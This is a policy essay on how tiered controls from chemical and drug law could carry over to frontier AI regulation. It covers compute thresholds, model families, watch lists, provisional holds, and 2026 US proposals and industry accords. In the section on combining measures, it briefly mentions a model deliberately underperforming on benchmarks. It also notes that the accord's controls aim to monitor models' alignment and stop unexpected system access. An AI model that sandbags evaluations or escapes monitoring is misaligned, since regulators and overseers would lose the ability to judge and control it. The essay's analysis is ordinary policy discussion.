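In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) contrast computing hardware with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. Hardware is more like a controlled material, because governments can detect it, measure it and keep it from particular buyers, and few companies make it. On this view, export control is a better model for rules on chips than for rules on finished models. Sastry and colleagues warn that algorithmic progress and small, specialised systems can weaken hardware controls, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from the controls and reviewing them periodically.

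Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the analogy with export control has done harm. They say US officials adopted compute thresholds because these fitted the existing licensing system, without first defining the harm they wanted to prevent. Their examples include Ukraine's military, which uses models with only millions of parameters on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. This is good evidence that export controls on top chips don't stop military uses of AI, but weaker evidence against safety laws such as California's SB 53, which cover general-purpose models. Sastry and colleagues also accept that small military systems need other rules, so the main dispute is whether a threshold is worth having before anyone has defined the harm.

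### Why a model is harder to place than a chemical

Two competent laboratories will identify the same compound, but a model's measured ability depends on its tools, its tuning and how hard the testers try. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, and a law puts it in a higher tier if it succeeds at least half the time. With one attempt, the model is far below the threshold. With 14 independent attempts, it has a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and with 50 it has a 92 per cent chance, so two honest testers who allow different numbers of attempts could put the same model in different tiers.

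Developers and users can also change a model after it has been classified. A chemist who alters a molecule makes a different chemical, which needs its own place on the list. But a developer can give a model new tools and keep its name, and anyone who has downloaded a model can retrain it without telling the developer. A test result therefore applies only to a model with the tools and safeguards it had when tested, and regulators would have to repeat the test when those changed.

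The small number of leading developers makes regulation easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which critiques a proposed US framework, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Chemical inspectors must choose among sites in dozens of countries, whereas an AI regulator could station staff at every leading company, which makes case-by-case judgement more practical. But each company releases several models, and as training becomes more efficient, more companies will be able to build dangerous ones.

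Those few companies hold most of the evidence. Police can seize a precursor and analyse it without the trafficker's help, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. Gupta and Reddie warn that companies can influence what gets audited when evaluators have to work through company-controlled interfaces. Chemical companies also declare their own production, but inspectors can visit their plants to check those declarations.

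Because of these differences, procedures for handling doubt should transfer to AI more easily than precise descriptions of what a list covers.

### A purpose clause above the tiers

An AI version of the general purpose criterion would apply to any system that someone builds or uses to cause serious harm, whatever its tier. Gupta and Reddie propose something close to this, defining AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially facilitate such effects. Because the definition includes intent, it distinguishes a terrorist from a scientist studying toxins. It also covers a system that can design new pathogens even if its developer means no harm, since capability alone is enough.

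The compute rules in the EU and California contain no such clause. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on the model's capability and reach, but not on anyone's purpose.

The proposed definition of weaponized AI is too broad to use as a prohibition. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a waterworks keep chlorine because the purpose is lawful and the quantity fits that purpose. Under the capability test alone, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could count as weaponized because it can find unknown software flaws, although defensive security workers also use that ability. Much ordinary military software also gives an army an asymmetric advantage.

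Drafters could address this by adding permitted purposes and requiring safeguards that fit them. A company could then offer a dangerous ability to vetted defenders but not to the public. Investigators would still have to prove what happened, which was also the difficulty in the epibatidine dispute.

### Families of related models

A family entry for AI would place a model and everything derived from it in the same tier, so that a fine-tuned or distilled version carried the same duties as the original. A 2025 bill in New York's legislature partly did this by covering some distilled models. The EU, by contrast, exempts most fine-tuning by outside companies because the modifications are too small to meet its one-third test.

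The problem with a family rule is that it would cover many harmless derivatives. A bank that tunes a model to read invoices has probably added no dangerous ability, but it would have to file the same paperwork as a frontier developer. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made a related complaint about the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined in November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the legislation "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

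VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Both sides might accept a narrower definition of a model family, in which a derivative inherits its parent's tier only if someone has removed safeguards or trained it further in a hazardous field. But outsiders may be unable to tell what a model derives from, so regulators would depend heavily on developers' records.

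### Several measures instead of one

SB 53 and the EU's designation criteria already consider factors besides compute. Gupta and Reddie want "live" benchmarks, which testers keep updating, to cover data and algorithms as well as compute.

As with the chip rules, a law's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines its measures. Suppose a regulator has three measures, each of which misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated.

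| A model is covered if it exceeds | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 66% | 0.1% |
| Any one measure | 3% | 27% |

In reality the errors would overlap, so the differences would be smaller, but the direction would be the same.

A developer may find it easier to train a model for a known benchmark than to hide a large training run. Gupta and Reddie themselves warn that industry-funded safety benchmarks can become "transparency theater". Regularly changing the questions helps against memorised answers, but not against a model that deliberately underperforms. This is a good reason to keep training compute as one of the measures, since underperforming on a test doesn't change it.

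### A watch list below the lowest tier

An AI watch list would let officials monitor models that are too small for any legal tier but show worrying abilities, much as the International Narcotics Control Board tracks unlisted precursors. The EU has part of such a system, because its scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues describe other sources of information, such as public data on developers' computing resources and reports from cloud providers.

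The voluntary US review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 covers the opposite end of the range. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but the government gained no authority to block a launch.

A watch list imposes no duties, so a secretive developer could ignore it. This matters less for models that anyone can download, because officials can test them without permission. Nobody can recall these models after release, so an early warning would be especially valuable. Publishing the list might direct attackers to the models most useful for attacks. The narcotics board keeps its own list confidential for a similar reason, but secrecy would protect less with AI because attackers can test public models themselves.

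### Provisional placement with an expiry date

When early tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, a regulator could place the model in the higher tier for a fixed period while testing continues. OpenAI did this voluntarily in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra before confirming the model's classification. Amodei's outline includes a narrower version, in which developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. VandeHei and Allen put the wait at 60 to 90 days.

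What happens when the period ends matters as much as its length. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before a model's release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If the deadline were 30 days and a thorough evaluation took 45, developers could release every model before CAISI finished evaluating it. Under a true provisional placement, the stricter duties would apply until the tests were complete or the maximum period ended.

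Developers could fairly object to bearing a heavy burden on mere suspicion. If a company released a new model every four months, a 90-day hold would cover three-quarters of the time each model is the company's newest. Governments may also keep extending a temporary measure, as Congress did ten times with the order on fentanyl-related substances.

A hold is less burdensome if it restricts fewer uses. Amodei's wait would restrict the use of a new model in developing later ones, and the company could presumably still use it for other work. A law could also require officials to publish new evidence before extending a hold, and pause the hold's time limit while a developer withholds information. Without the pause, a developer could escape the higher tier by answering questions slowly.

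### Amendment by an expert body

AI thresholds go out of date quickly, which is a reason to let a specialist agency revise them. The nerve-agent amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 600 days from proposal to entry into force. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls about 19-fold in that time. The EU lets the Commission revise thresholds unless Parliament or the Council objects, while California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53.

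But an agency that can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too. Gupta and Reddie describe how the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, sorting countries into tiers with different access to chips and model weights. Within four months, after a change of administration, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie object that the department did not address the weapons risks that had motivated the rule. In their view, officials had never defined "weaponization", so nobody had to show that the danger had changed.

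The UN drug conventions separate scientific findings from the political decision about how strictly to control a drug, and an AI law could do the same. An expert panel could determine what a model can do, and an accountable official could then choose its tier. The law could also require the agency to explain what new evidence about risk justifies raising a threshold. A government could still change its priorities, but the reason for the change would be easier to see.

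Independent experts would be harder to find than in chemistry, because much of the relevant knowledge is inside the regulated companies. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it was important to have AI expertise that AI companies don't own (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

### Who would set the tiers in the United States

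US proposals differ on whether government or industry should make these decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases possible legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the industry's overall pace. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already called in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

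The November outline would apply inside the companies as well as at release. Stanton reports that the government could block a model's training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk, and that evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices.

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. At the September launch of its accord with AI companies, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

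| Scheme | Binding? | Who examines the models | Can the government block one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | No | National security agencies | No |
| White House accord | No | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | No |
| Framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology | Proposed as mandatory | CAISI | No |
| Amodei's outline | Proposed as mandatory | Government agencies or testers they license | Yes |

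The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

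The White House calls these "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards. If so, the companies could set six different minimums by the January deadline. None of the announced commitments sorts models into tiers. Regulators could still build on the accord if the companies published their standards and the auditors compared them.

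Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", by which he means rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. His economic point is sound. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earned $10 billion, but 20 per cent from one that earned $50 million. Gupta and Reddie make a similar criticism of compute thresholds, which they say give the owners of large infrastructure more influence over the rules.

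Whether this happens depends on the law's scope. A rule covering only the five or so frontier laboratories would spare the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect, but a rule with a low threshold or a broad family definition might not. Amodei's outline would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which is an unusual request from a company that only wants protection from competitors. The plan could still be self-interested, since a rich company may accept high costs if its rivals can't pay them.

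Companies also keep their influence when safety is left to them, as Sacks favoured in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Under the accord, they choose their auditors and apparently write their own standards. The charge of capture is a good reason to limit the law's scope and keep companies from choosing their examiners, but a weaker reason to have no binding law.

### Discretion and fixed numbers

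People who distrust regulators worry most about a standard such as "unacceptable risk". An official could use it to help a favoured company or delay a disfavoured one, which would have no number to prove its case. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Vague terms can also leave a regulator with too little power. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that nothing in the framework it reviewed is enforceable until someone defines the terms. A company with good lawyers can dispute an undefined standard for months, and its model may be obsolete before a court decides.

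Fixed numerical thresholds give companies certainty about what is restricted, but also let them design products to fall just below the limit. Nvidia's chips for China are the clearest example. In a personal blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) says the US testing framework uses a classified threshold, which is harder to design around but would be unfair in a binding law.

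Some numerical thresholds also provide less certainty than they seem to. A confidential Anthropic draft, which Politico obtained in October, would have the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Nobody can measure that harm before a model is released. Officials would also have to decide whether a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage met the threshold. They would need as much judgement to apply this test as to apply "unacceptable risk".

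A law can use a numerical threshold for some decisions and judgement for others. Compute could remain the first filter for choosing which models to test, but officials could also call in models below the published threshold, so developers would gain less by staying just under it. The rarer decision to block a model could rest on a broader standard, with written reasons and a right of appeal. This would still require an agency with enough skilled staff to do the testing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, even mandatory evaluations would not carry real force until CAISI had the people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.
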